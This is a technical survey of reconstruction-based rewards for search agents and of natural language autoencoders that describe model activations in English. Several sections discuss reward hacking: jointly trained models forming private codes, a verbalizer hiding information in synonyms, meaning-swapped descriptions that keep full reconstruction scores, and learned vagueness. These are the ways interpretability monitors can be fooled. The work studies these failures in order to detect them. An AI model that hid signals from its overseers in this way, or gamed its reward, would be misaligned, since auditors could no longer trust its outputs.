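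On competition problems, Yin and colleagues compared the lexical reward with a language-model judge and embedding similarity, measuring how well each separated texts the model had trained on from texts it had not. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the lexical reward scored 81.3, the judge 78.8 and embedding similarity 76.9, compared with 74.8 without reinforcement learning. They found the two model-based rewards especially easy to exploit. The comparison used a single run on one dataset, and it favours lexical scores because a paraphrase is poor evidence that a model memorised a text, so it doesn't show that a search agent should have to recover the user's exact words.

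Even close recovery can miss the one detail that matters. In one of their examples, the model reproduced most of a solution about powers of a matrix, including the observation that they repeat every three steps, but gave the answer as 2010 instead of 4018. Similarly, a recovered question can be perfect except for one wrong year or name.

### Scoring names and numbers separately

Zhao and colleagues tested this problem directly when they recovered texts from activations. One reward measured whether another model could work out the main point from the recovered text, and a second did the same for a specific detail. A third, a rule-based score, compared the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the recovered text contains "Alice" and "London", one item matches out of five in total, and the score is $2 \times 1 / 5 = 0.4$. They trained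 the model on pairs of better and worse outputs instead of using GRPO:

| Reward | Main point | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Main point only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Names and numbers only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding the main point alone made the recovered texts more informative but less accurate about names and numbers. Combining the rewards kept most of the gain and nearly all of the accuracy. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, brought no improvement, with a main-point score of 0.247 and a detail score of 0.332.

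A similar check on names and numbers could help a search reward detect a change from 1954 to 1945. It would miss the change in the question about the structural engineer, because each version contains only one name, "Burj Khalifa". A language model could judge whether the two questions are equivalent, but that would add another learned score for the agent to exploit.

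## Training the reconstructor together with the model

A frozen reconstructor suits search because language models can already read queries and search results. No existing model can read some other kinds of output well, so researchers have to train a reconstructor alongside the model that writes them. This usually improves recovery of the input, but the two models can develop a code that other readers misinterpret.

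The best-studied example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's internal state in English, and another to rebuild that state from the description. Anthropic, where they work, uses the method to examine new Claude models before release.

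### What changes when both sides learn

Training a mediocre reconstructor on an agent's trajectories brings its guesses closer to those of an ideal reader, so the reward can rise even if the trajectories don't change.

The reconstructor learns from any regularity in the outputs, not only from their meaning. If an agent uses question marks slightly more often when the user asks about a tower, a reconstructor in training can pick up this weak pattern, and the agent then gets more reward by making the pattern stronger. A private code like CycleGAN's can develop this way without either model planning it.

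### How the autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works on one activation at a time, the vector of several thousand numbers that one layer of a language model produces for one token. It turns the activation into text and back, using two modified copies of the model that produced it:

- The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
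- The reconstructor reads only the description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned map that turns its own state at the last token into a guess at the activation.

Both models train to reduce the same loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \| h - R(z) \|^2 \right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is its description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

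$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \, \| h - \bar{h} \|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so it learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The error can't pass back through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$. For the openly available models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO on groups of descriptions of the same activation. Both models are updated on every batch. The reconstructor is held fixed for the verbalizer's reward within a step, but it has changed by the next step.

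### Why the descriptions are in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. A string of nonsense would earn full reward if the reconstructor could decode it. They rely on two other parts of the training to keep the description in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start before training them together, because a fresh copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when it does. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE)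 of about 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

Joint training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The other part is a KL penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it had just after the warm start. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

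$$r(h, z) = -\| h - R(z) \|^2 - \beta \log \frac{V(z \mid h)}{V_0(z \mid h)}$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is much larger for gibberish than for a subtle code. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would write "big" or "large" with equal probability, and the trained one always picks between them according to some feature of the activation. The logarithm for that word is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the trained verbalizer always writes a garbled token that originally had a probability of one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.8, twenty times as much. The verbalizer will therefore use a code built from synonyms if the gain in reconstruction outweighs this fairly small penalty. The penalty also favours true statements only where the warm-started verbalizer already did.

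Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. The penalty compares the description with what the unmodified language model would write without seeing the activation. This keeps the text fluent, but it also penalises everything the description conveys about the activation, including accurate information.

### A high score with swapped meanings

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a reconstruction score can't show whether the words have their usual meaning. Take any one-to-one rewriting $\sigma$ of texts, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Let the verbalizer apply the swap to everything it writes, and let the reconstructor undo the swap before reading. Then

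$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = R(z)$$

The rebuilt activation and every score based on it are the same as before. But a person who reads the descriptions will now think the model is processing a mouse when it is processing a rabbit, and no level of FVE can rule out this error.

The proof shows that such a pair could exist, but it doesn't show that training produces one. The KL penalty, unlike the reconstruction score, depends on the words. A verbalizer that had learned to write "rabbit" during the warm start would incur a larger KL penalty if it switched to "mouse".

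An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that the words "rabbit" and "mouse" kept their meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the model's state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

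### Looking for a hidden code

If a description carries information in its exact wording, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should make the activation harder to reconstruct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but those edits also remove ordinary information. They concluded there was little evidence of a hidden code.

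Some codes would survive a paraphrase. For instance, a French translation keeps a king's name, even if the verbalizer and reconstructor use that name to signal something unrelated. A stricter check is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that has never trained with this verbalizer. Denamganaï did this with published NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, by having each reconstructor read the descriptions from the other model's verbalizer.

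Each reconstructor had to choose a true account of a conversation over false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. With Qwen as the model, its own reconstructor did no better than Gemma's. With Gemma as the model, its own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma and its reconstructor share some private conventions. But when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, Gemma's own reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's. Denamganaï gives no explanation for this reversal.

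### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements in the descriptions, a problem known as confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never mentions. Statements about a text's general theme were more often right than those about names, quotations and other details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. During training, the share of false statements stayed about the same, while the writing steadily got worse.

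They then deleted individual statements to see which ones the reconstruction depended on. Removing a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the effect was noisy for single texts. Among the false statements, those related to the passage mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close the wording is to the passage's subject matter, and that true statements do well mainly because they tend to be closest. For example, a wrong name for a Korean source still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

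*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a similar approach but reverses single claims instead of deleting them. It separates whether a claim is true from whether the reconstruction depends on it, because a reconstruction can depend on false wording. It also warns that an edit that changes more than the intended claim can make the dependence look several times stronger than it is.

Denamganaï cites a more extreme case, an NLA whose warm start used deliberately implausible descriptions. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for a normal NLA, but its FVE was nearly as high (0.68 versus 0.70). The normal NLA was itself weak, given how few of its claims were plausible.

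### Text inversion

Just as an agent can copy the user's question, a verbalizer can restate the passage that the model was reading. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and describes it in activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

Restating the passage works especially well in an NLA because the reconstructor started as a copy of the model that produced the activation, so it tends to produce a similar activation when it reads the same text. Chalnev considers this the central problem with the method. A restatement may be accurate, but someone examining the model already has the passage and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

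Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation but argue that full text inversion is impossible in their setup, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the passages are longer. However, the verbalizer may need to quote little more than one phrase to get a good score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Claude, so the figure could differ for other models.

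They also found that giving the verbalizer more activations can increase copying. A version that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Its FVE was about 0.8, and it scored no worse on most other tests.

### Testing for more than the text

The most direct test is to remove the activation and see whether the results change. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that such methods can succeed on earlier benchmarks without access to the model's internal state. The paper on activation oracles also recommends this control, along with tasks where the text gives no help. On three such tasks, the oracles performed at or near chance. For example, when they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers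 whatever the problem was.

Chalnev's verbalizer failed in a similar way, mostly giving numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, found the first digit of the answer every time on medium-difficulty problems, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer did not report.

NLAs did better in a test that held the text constant. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used twelve models trained with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word without writing it. The models came from four base models and three secret words, "moon", "ship" and "snow". The team gave them identical prompts that contained none of these words, and used verbalizers trained only on the base models. The descriptions included the model's own secret word at 12%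 to 25% of token positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping model and has a verbalizer describe the difference. The subtraction should cancel much of what both models represent about the passage. The descriptions reveal the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models, and further reinforcement learning on activation differences improves results on models not used in that training.

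These experiments show that text inversion cannot explain everything in the descriptions. But the secret words are an unusually easy target, because the researchers trained each model to keep one word relevant throughout a conversation.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward would be the wrong one even without copying, because the reconstructor only needs to identify an activation to rebuild it. They give the example of a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the reward, and a false claim about the state's purpose could be rewarded just as much. They would test such a claim by changing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour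 changes as predicted.

In Chalnev's results, the reconstructor matched a description to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, even though the descriptions often got people and objects wrong. In one description, Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles.

Denamganaï measured this difference using theory from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop shared signals. NLA training resembles a game in which a listener must rebuild what the speaker saw. Someone who monitors a model must instead decide which of several statements about the model is true, and training never requires the description to rule out a false alternative.

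For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and altered one or two claims in each to make up to eight false versions. Different readers then tried to rank the true account above the others. To correct for clues in the wording, Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from an unrelated conversation and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with unrelated evidence}}{1 - \text{score with unrelated evidence}}$$

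A gain of 0% means the evidence did not help, and 100% means it led to a perfect ranking. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reader and evidence | Finding the right conversation (chance is 0.5) | Gain on altered claims (%) | Gain after rewording the true account (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.970 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Language model, NLA description | 0.857 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
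| The NLA's own reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 0.806 | 18.1 | 7.3 |

The descriptions were good enough to tell conversations apart but did little to help spot a false claim. The reconstructors' gains mostly disappeared when the true account was reworded, so they probably came from word choice. With descriptions of Gemma's activations, the language model's gain was about 25%.

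The verbalizer may be only part of the problem, because each description covers one activation from near the end of the conversation, and that activation may not retain every detail. A linear probe on the same activation had a gain of only 17.3%.

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

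Part of the trouble may come from squared error. The best guess under squared error is the average of all activations that fit the description, so extra detail doesn't improve the reward if it leaves that average unchanged. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation is a single number, and a vague description fits −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally well. The best guess is 0, with an average squared error of 2.5. A more precise verbalizer could distinguish the pair −1 and 1 from the pair −2 and 2, but the best guess would still be 0 for both pairs, and the average error would still be 2.5. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes Flow-NLA, which instead rewards a description for helping to remove noise from the activation, so the reward can depend on more than the average.

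### More training and a better recipe

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became better at revealing secret words but worse at showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book excerpt was written. The reconstruction reward rose throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

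They made three changes that together improved most of the scores:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only one.
- It also receives a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text.
- For the last 50 rounds, a language-model judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones.

The judge made the descriptions more accurate, but only a short period of judging worked well. When Bazzani and Mossing used a judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid false claims by being vague. The judge checks claims only against the passage and its likely continuations, so it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most needs to trust.

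In one evaluation that did not improve, the task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï found such information with a probe, but in a different model and with different hints, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Their results also suggest that a description can be more useful to a model than the text it describes. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a blog author's age, an essay writer's native language or a book's period better from the descriptions than from the text itself. The clues were in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 could use them much better than Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B could not report them when asked directly.

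### When to freeze the reconstructor

A designer should normally freeze the reconstructor if an existing model can already read the output. This is the case for search, where training the reconstructor would bring little benefit and would let it learn the agent's habits. A frozen model also continues to interpret words in their usual sense.

Training the reconstructor together with the model makes sense when no suitable reconstructor exists. Before this work, no ready-made model could turn an English description into one of Claude's activations. Joint training also reduces the reward for exploiting a reconstructor's quirks, because the reconstructor keeps learning what the outputs indicate. The two models may develop a private code, but this matters less if nobody needs to read the output, as with the simulated robots in DIAYN.

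If people will read the output, a model and reconstructor trained together need a warm start on ordinary language, a KL penalty, and regular tests with paraphrased text and an outside reconstructor. Paraphrasing each output before the reconstructor reads it during training might also help, but would require an extra model call. A designer could instead freeze the reconstructor after the warm start, but it would then have learned only the style of the warm-start summaries.

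None of these measures stops plain copying, because an outside reconstructor can read a copied passage as easily as the original partner can. Chalnev suggests using a reconstructor that is not a copy of the model under study, to make restating the passage less effective, but is unsure whether this would work.

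## Training a search agent on the reward, and the results

Cycle-Consistent Search trains only the agent and keeps the reconstructor fixed. An and colleagues trained agents this way from three of Alibaba's Qwen models and tested them on seven sets of questions. On average, the agents scored about as well as agents trained with correct answers, and the differences are too small to show which reward is better. One comparison with another method that needs no correct answers depends on a score that looks wrong.

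### One training step

Each step uses 512 questions:

1. The agent attempts each question five times, which gives 2,560 trajectories. It samples its words at random from its own probabilities, so the five attempts usually differ.
2. The filter deletes the final response from each trajectory and masks the names in the queries.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each filtered trajectory and writes the question it thinks the user asked, or "N/A".
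4. The embedding model compares that question with the original, and the similarity is the reward.
5. GRPO converts the five rewards for each question into advantages.
6. The training software updates the agent's parameters.

A trajectory can have at most four actions. In the loop that Jin and colleagues designed, the final answer counts as an action. So does a turn in which the model writes neither a query nor an answer, after which the software adds a sentence telling it to rethink. If An and colleagues count the same way, the complete Burj Khalifa run uses all four actions on three searches and a response, so an agent that wasted a turn could not finish it.

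The update covers only the tokens that the agent wrote. For a trajectory with advantage $A$, it increases

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t} \sum_t I_t \, \min\big(\rho_t A, \; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2) \, A\big)$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for a token from the agent and 0 for a token from the search engine. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote the trajectory. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. An and colleagues update the parameters twice per step, on 256 questions each time, so the probabilities have already changed by the second update. If a word in a good trajectory had a probability of 10%, the formula stops rewarding further increases at 12%. In a bad trajectory it stops rewarding decreases at 8%. The penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.01.

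The words of the final response get the same advantage as the queries, although the reconstructor never receives that response. Training therefore makes a wrong answer more probable when it follows a good series of searches.

### Settings and cost

The agent trains for 300 steps on 153,600 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. According to *SD-Search* (2026), which trains on the same mixture, the two sets contain 169,615 training questions, so the agent completes less than one full pass. Both sets include correct answers, but the reconstruction reward does not use them.

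An and colleagues used 32 H100 graphics processors for each run. The reward also requires one call to Gemini per trajectory, or 768,000 calls per full run. Each search can return up to 8,192 tokens, so a call covering three searches could contain almost 25,000 tokens. If every call were that long, a full run would send Gemini about 19 billion tokens, though most search results are probably much shorter.

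An and colleagues describe this overhead as small compared with the rest of the training, but give no figures. Timings in *SD-Search* make the claim plausible for time. In a similar training run for a 3-billion-parameter model, a step took 92 seconds, of which generating the trajectories took 66 and computing exact-match rewards and advantages took less than 3. Calls to a reconstructor can run in parallel, so they need not slow training much. They still cost money and make training depend on a commercial model that its provider may change or withdraw. A rubric judge has the same drawback, while exact matching, TTRL and RLIF need no outside model to compute the reward.

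### Average scores

Three of the seven test sets, NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, contain general questions that often need only one search. The other four, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, contain multi-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with the stored correct one. It accepted different wording, and even hedged answers, as long as they included the right information and nothing that contradicted it. These are the shares of answers it marked as correct, averaged over the seven sets:

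| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompting method) | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.607 |
| Correct answers (Search-R1) | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Reconstruction reward | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| Rubric judge | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.624 |
| Agreement (TTRL) | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.583 |
| Confidence (RLIF) | 0.526 | 0.574 | 0.582 |

For all three models, the reconstruction reward has the highest average of the four methods that need no correct answers. It leads the rubric judge, the next best, by 0.026, 0.057 and 0.038. Compared with training on correct answers, it is 0.005 ahead on the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.013 behind on the 4-billion one and 0.013 ahead on the 32-billion one.

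Almost any sensible reward would probably produce some of the improvement over the untrained models. When An and colleagues prompted the 4-billion-parameter model to search using Search-o1, it averaged 0.364, which was worse than when they gave it ten retrieved passages (0.461). Training it on its own confidence raised the average to 0.574, and training it on the reconstruction reward instead raised it to 0.636. Much of what this model had to learn may have been how to use the search tool. The 32-billion-parameter model already searched well, and training it with either TTRL or RLIF left it below the untrained agent's 0.607.

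### How much scores vary between runs

Two training runs with the same settings can give different scores, because the order of the questions and the agent's choice of words depend on random numbers. An and colleagues report one score per model and test set, without error bars, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

Other researchers have measured how much scores vary between training runs on the same seven sets. *SD-Search* trained each of three methods with five random seeds, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.008. *IG-Search* (2026) found 0.005 to 0.008 over three seeds, and *Search-E1* (2026) found 0.006. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.008, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $0.008 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.011. By this measure, a gap of 0.005 is well within chance, and a gap of 0.013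 could easily be chance too. The gaps of 0.026 and 0.057 over the rubric judge on the two smaller models are harder to attribute to chance. The three papers measured variation using 3-billion-parameter models and exact matching, so it may differ for An and colleagues' models and their more lenient grading.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.005 lead of the agent trained on reconstruction comes entirely from Bamboogle, the smallest test set. Bamboogle has 125 questions and PopQA has 14,267, but both count equally in the average. The agent trained on reconstruction answered 60.8% of the Bamboogle questions correctly, and the one trained on correct answers 56.8%, a difference of five questions. Without Bamboogle, the agent trained on correct answers is ahead by 0.001. If every question counted equally, it would be ahead by 0.659 to 0.655, assuming An and colleagues used the complete test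 sets.

### Single facts and chains of searches

An and colleagues designed the reward with chains of searches in mind, so one might expect it to do best on multi-hop questions. Separate averages for the two kinds of test set show a different pattern:

| Model and test sets | Reconstruction | Correct answers | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.465 |
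| Qwen3-4B, general | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, multi-hop | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.609 |

On multi-hop questions, training on correct answers scored slightly higher than training on the reconstruction reward for all three models, mainly because of 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it led by 0.050, 0.062 and 0.018. Both of the reconstruction reward's overall wins come from the general questions. Its multi-hop scores are still far above the rubric judge's on the two smaller models, which is the best evidence in the table that the reward teaches agents to search in several steps.

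The reconstruction reward's win on the 32-billion model may also be due more to a weak baseline than to the reward. The baseline, the same model trained on correct answers, scored 0.681 on NQ and 0.578 on PopQA. The 4-billion model scored 0.760 and 0.671 after the same kind of training. The untrained 32-billion model with Search-o1 also beat the baseline, at 0.722 and 0.608, even though NQ was one of the baseline's two training sets. Without these two test sets, the baseline is ahead of the agent trained on the reconstruction reward, by 0.657 to 0.655.

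Part of the explanation could be that the correct-answer reward gave credit only for exact matches in training, while Gemini accepted other wordings in the test. An agent trained with Gemini's grades as its reward would also be using correct answers, and might do better than the one in the table. An and colleagues did not try this, so they have matched one common way of using correct answers, not necessarily the best one.

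### Scores that look wrong

The agent trained with the rubric judge on the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 0.556 on TriviaQA. Every other search agent built on this model, including the untrained one, scored between 0.870 and 0.896, and the agents trained with the same judge on the two smaller models scored 0.865 and 0.893. An and colleagues do not comment on the low score, which could be a misprint, a fault in the evaluation or a real failure.

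The rubric judge's TriviaQA score changes the ranking. On the other six sets, the judge averages 0.636 and the reconstruction reward 0.623. A TriviaQA score above 0.819 would have put the judge ahead overall, and a score of 0.88 would have raised its average to 0.671, the highest in the table for any model. So the claim that reconstruction is the best reward that doesn't use correct answers is well supported for the two smaller models but not for the largest. A larger model may benefit more from a judge, but this one comparison is too uncertain to show it.

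A second error is probably harmless. The seven TTRL scores for the 7-billion-parameter model average 0.494, but the printed average is 0.544. The mistake is probably in the TriviaQA score, which is printed as 0.500. Replacing it with 0.852 gives exactly the printed average, and the other trained agents scored similarly on TriviaQA, from 0.846 to 0.880. For the 4-billion-parameter model, TTRL scored only 0.018 on MuSiQue, while the other trained agents scored between 0.189 and 0.277. Even a score of 0.18 would raise its average only to 0.566. TTRL stays well behind the reconstruction reward with or without these changes.

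The other agents learned from NQ and HotpotQA, but An and colleagues trained TTRL separately on each test set's questions, without the answers. Practising on the test questions should help, but 300 steps of 512 questions would go through Bamboogle's 125 questions more than 1,200 times, giving a wrong majority answer many chances to become fixed.

### Open-ended research

An and colleagues also tested the two smaller models on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of open-ended requests in ten areas, including science and historical analysis. The agent has to write a long response supported by evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades it against detailed criteria written for the benchmark. The reconstruction reward gave the best overall result for both models. Its lead over each alternative, as a percentage of the other method's score, was:

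| Compared with | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training (Search-o1) | 7.9% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers (Search-R1) | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Confidence (RLIF) | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| Rubric judge | 10.0% | 7.9% |

These leads over training on correct answers are much larger than any in the main results. The percentages also imply that training on correct answers made the 7-billion-parameter model about 6% worse than the untrained agent and barely changed the 4-billion one. Giving credit only for an exact short answer does not reward the agent for writing a full report, and may weaken its ability to write one. The reconstruction reward ignores the final response, so it does not push the agent towards short answers.

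It is useful that the agents keep an ability that exact matching damages, but this is not the same as learning to do research. An and colleagues trained the agents on NQ and HotpotQA, which consist of short factual questions, so they haven't shown what happens when an agent trains on research requests. Such requests are where a reward that doesn't require correct answers is most needed. A request for a long report may also be harder to reconstruct, because many different requests could lead to the same searches.

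The rubric judge did worse even though its criteria covered the quality of the final response. The grader and the reconstructor are both Gemini models, as in the main experiments, but this probably matters little because the reward does not depend on the response.

### The search engine and the credit for each search

An and colleagues gave all the agents that search for themselves the same search interface, so differences in search tools cannot explain the ranking, though a different tool might have changed it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained search agents on a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia with four methods, all of which use correct answers. They found that the copy lacked 295,331 of the documents needed for three multi-hop datasets. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on a missing document.

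The agents still learned from many of those questions. One trained with Search-R1's reward answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases, and received full credit. Agents trained after Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher on the same tests, which was more than the difference between the four training methods. Search-R1 also moved from third place to first. The format of the agent's queries affected scores too. With the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.2% in one format and 39.6% in another. The gaps of 0.5 and 1.3 points between rewarding reconstruction and rewarding correct answers are small compared with these effects.

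Missing documents could favour a reconstruction reward over an exact-match reward. An agent that guesses the right answer from memory earns full credit for an exact match even when the documents are missing. With a reconstruction reward, the filter removes the guess before it reaches the reconstructor, and the search results probably can't support a reconstruction of the question, so the trajectory should score poorly. An experiment with an incomplete and a complete document collection could test this.

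Cycle-Consistent Search also gives every action in a trajectory the same credit. An agent could in principle learn more from a run with two good searches and one bad one if the method scored each search separately, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the plain reward for a correct final answer had the highest average in three of five settings, ahead of three methods that give credit for individual steps.

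### Another method without correct answers

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, gave separate credit to each search without using correct answers. They published the method in May, a month after Cycle-Consistent Search, and tested it on the same seven sets. It samples several trajectories for a question and groups the final answers by meaning, so "2.7 million" and "2,700,000" belong together. Each group $c$ gets a weight $w(c)$, which grows with the number of answers in it and with how well the search results support them. The reward for step $t$ of a trajectory that ends in group $c$ is

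$$r_t = w(c) \Big[ \log p(c \mid \tau_{\leq t}) - \log p(c \mid \tau_{\leq t-1}) \Big]$$

where $p(c \mid \tau_{\leq t})$ is the agent's estimated probability of giving an answer from that group after step $t$. Suppose the group for "2.7 million" has a weight of 0.6, and finding the architect's birthplace raises its probability from 5% to 40%. The search then earns $0.6 \times \log 8$, or about 1.25. If it does not change the probability, it earns nothing.

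Hu and colleagues trained agents with a reward that involves no reconstruction and graded their answers by exact match. The agent based on Qwen3-4B averaged 0.360, compared with 0.371 for the same model trained on correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, both averaged 0.388. Hu and colleagues did not include Cycle-Consistent Search in their comparison, and their scores are not comparable with An and colleagues' because their grading is much stricter. But both groups came about equally close to the results of training on correct answers, so reconstruction is not necessary to get this close.

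TTRL also scored much closer to training on correct answers in Hu and colleagues' experiments. It was 0.027 behind on the smaller model and 0.014 behind on the larger, whereas An and colleagues found gaps between 0.057 and 0.106. Hu and colleagues trained TTRL on ordinary training questions, while An and colleagues trained it separately on each test set. This difference may explain part of the reconstruction reward's lead over TTRL.

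### Related rewards since April 2026

None of the later work described here repeats An and colleagues' experiment, but researchers have used similar loops for other tasks. Ying, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Iron*, applied one to agents that operate computers and phones by looking at the screen. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. The same model then reads the actions so far and the current screen, infers what the user wanted, and judges whether this matches the actual instruction. If $z_{\text{align}}$ and $z_{\text{misalign}}$ are the model's raw scores for a match and a mismatch, the reward is

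$$r = \sigma(z_{\text{align}} - z_{\text{misalign}})$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward guides a search through possible actions and selects trajectories for ordinary training, so it does not feed into GRPO. Failed trajectories are useful as well. If the agent was supposed to find a red shelf but found a black one, the inferred goal can replace the instruction, and the run becomes a successful example of finding a black shelf.

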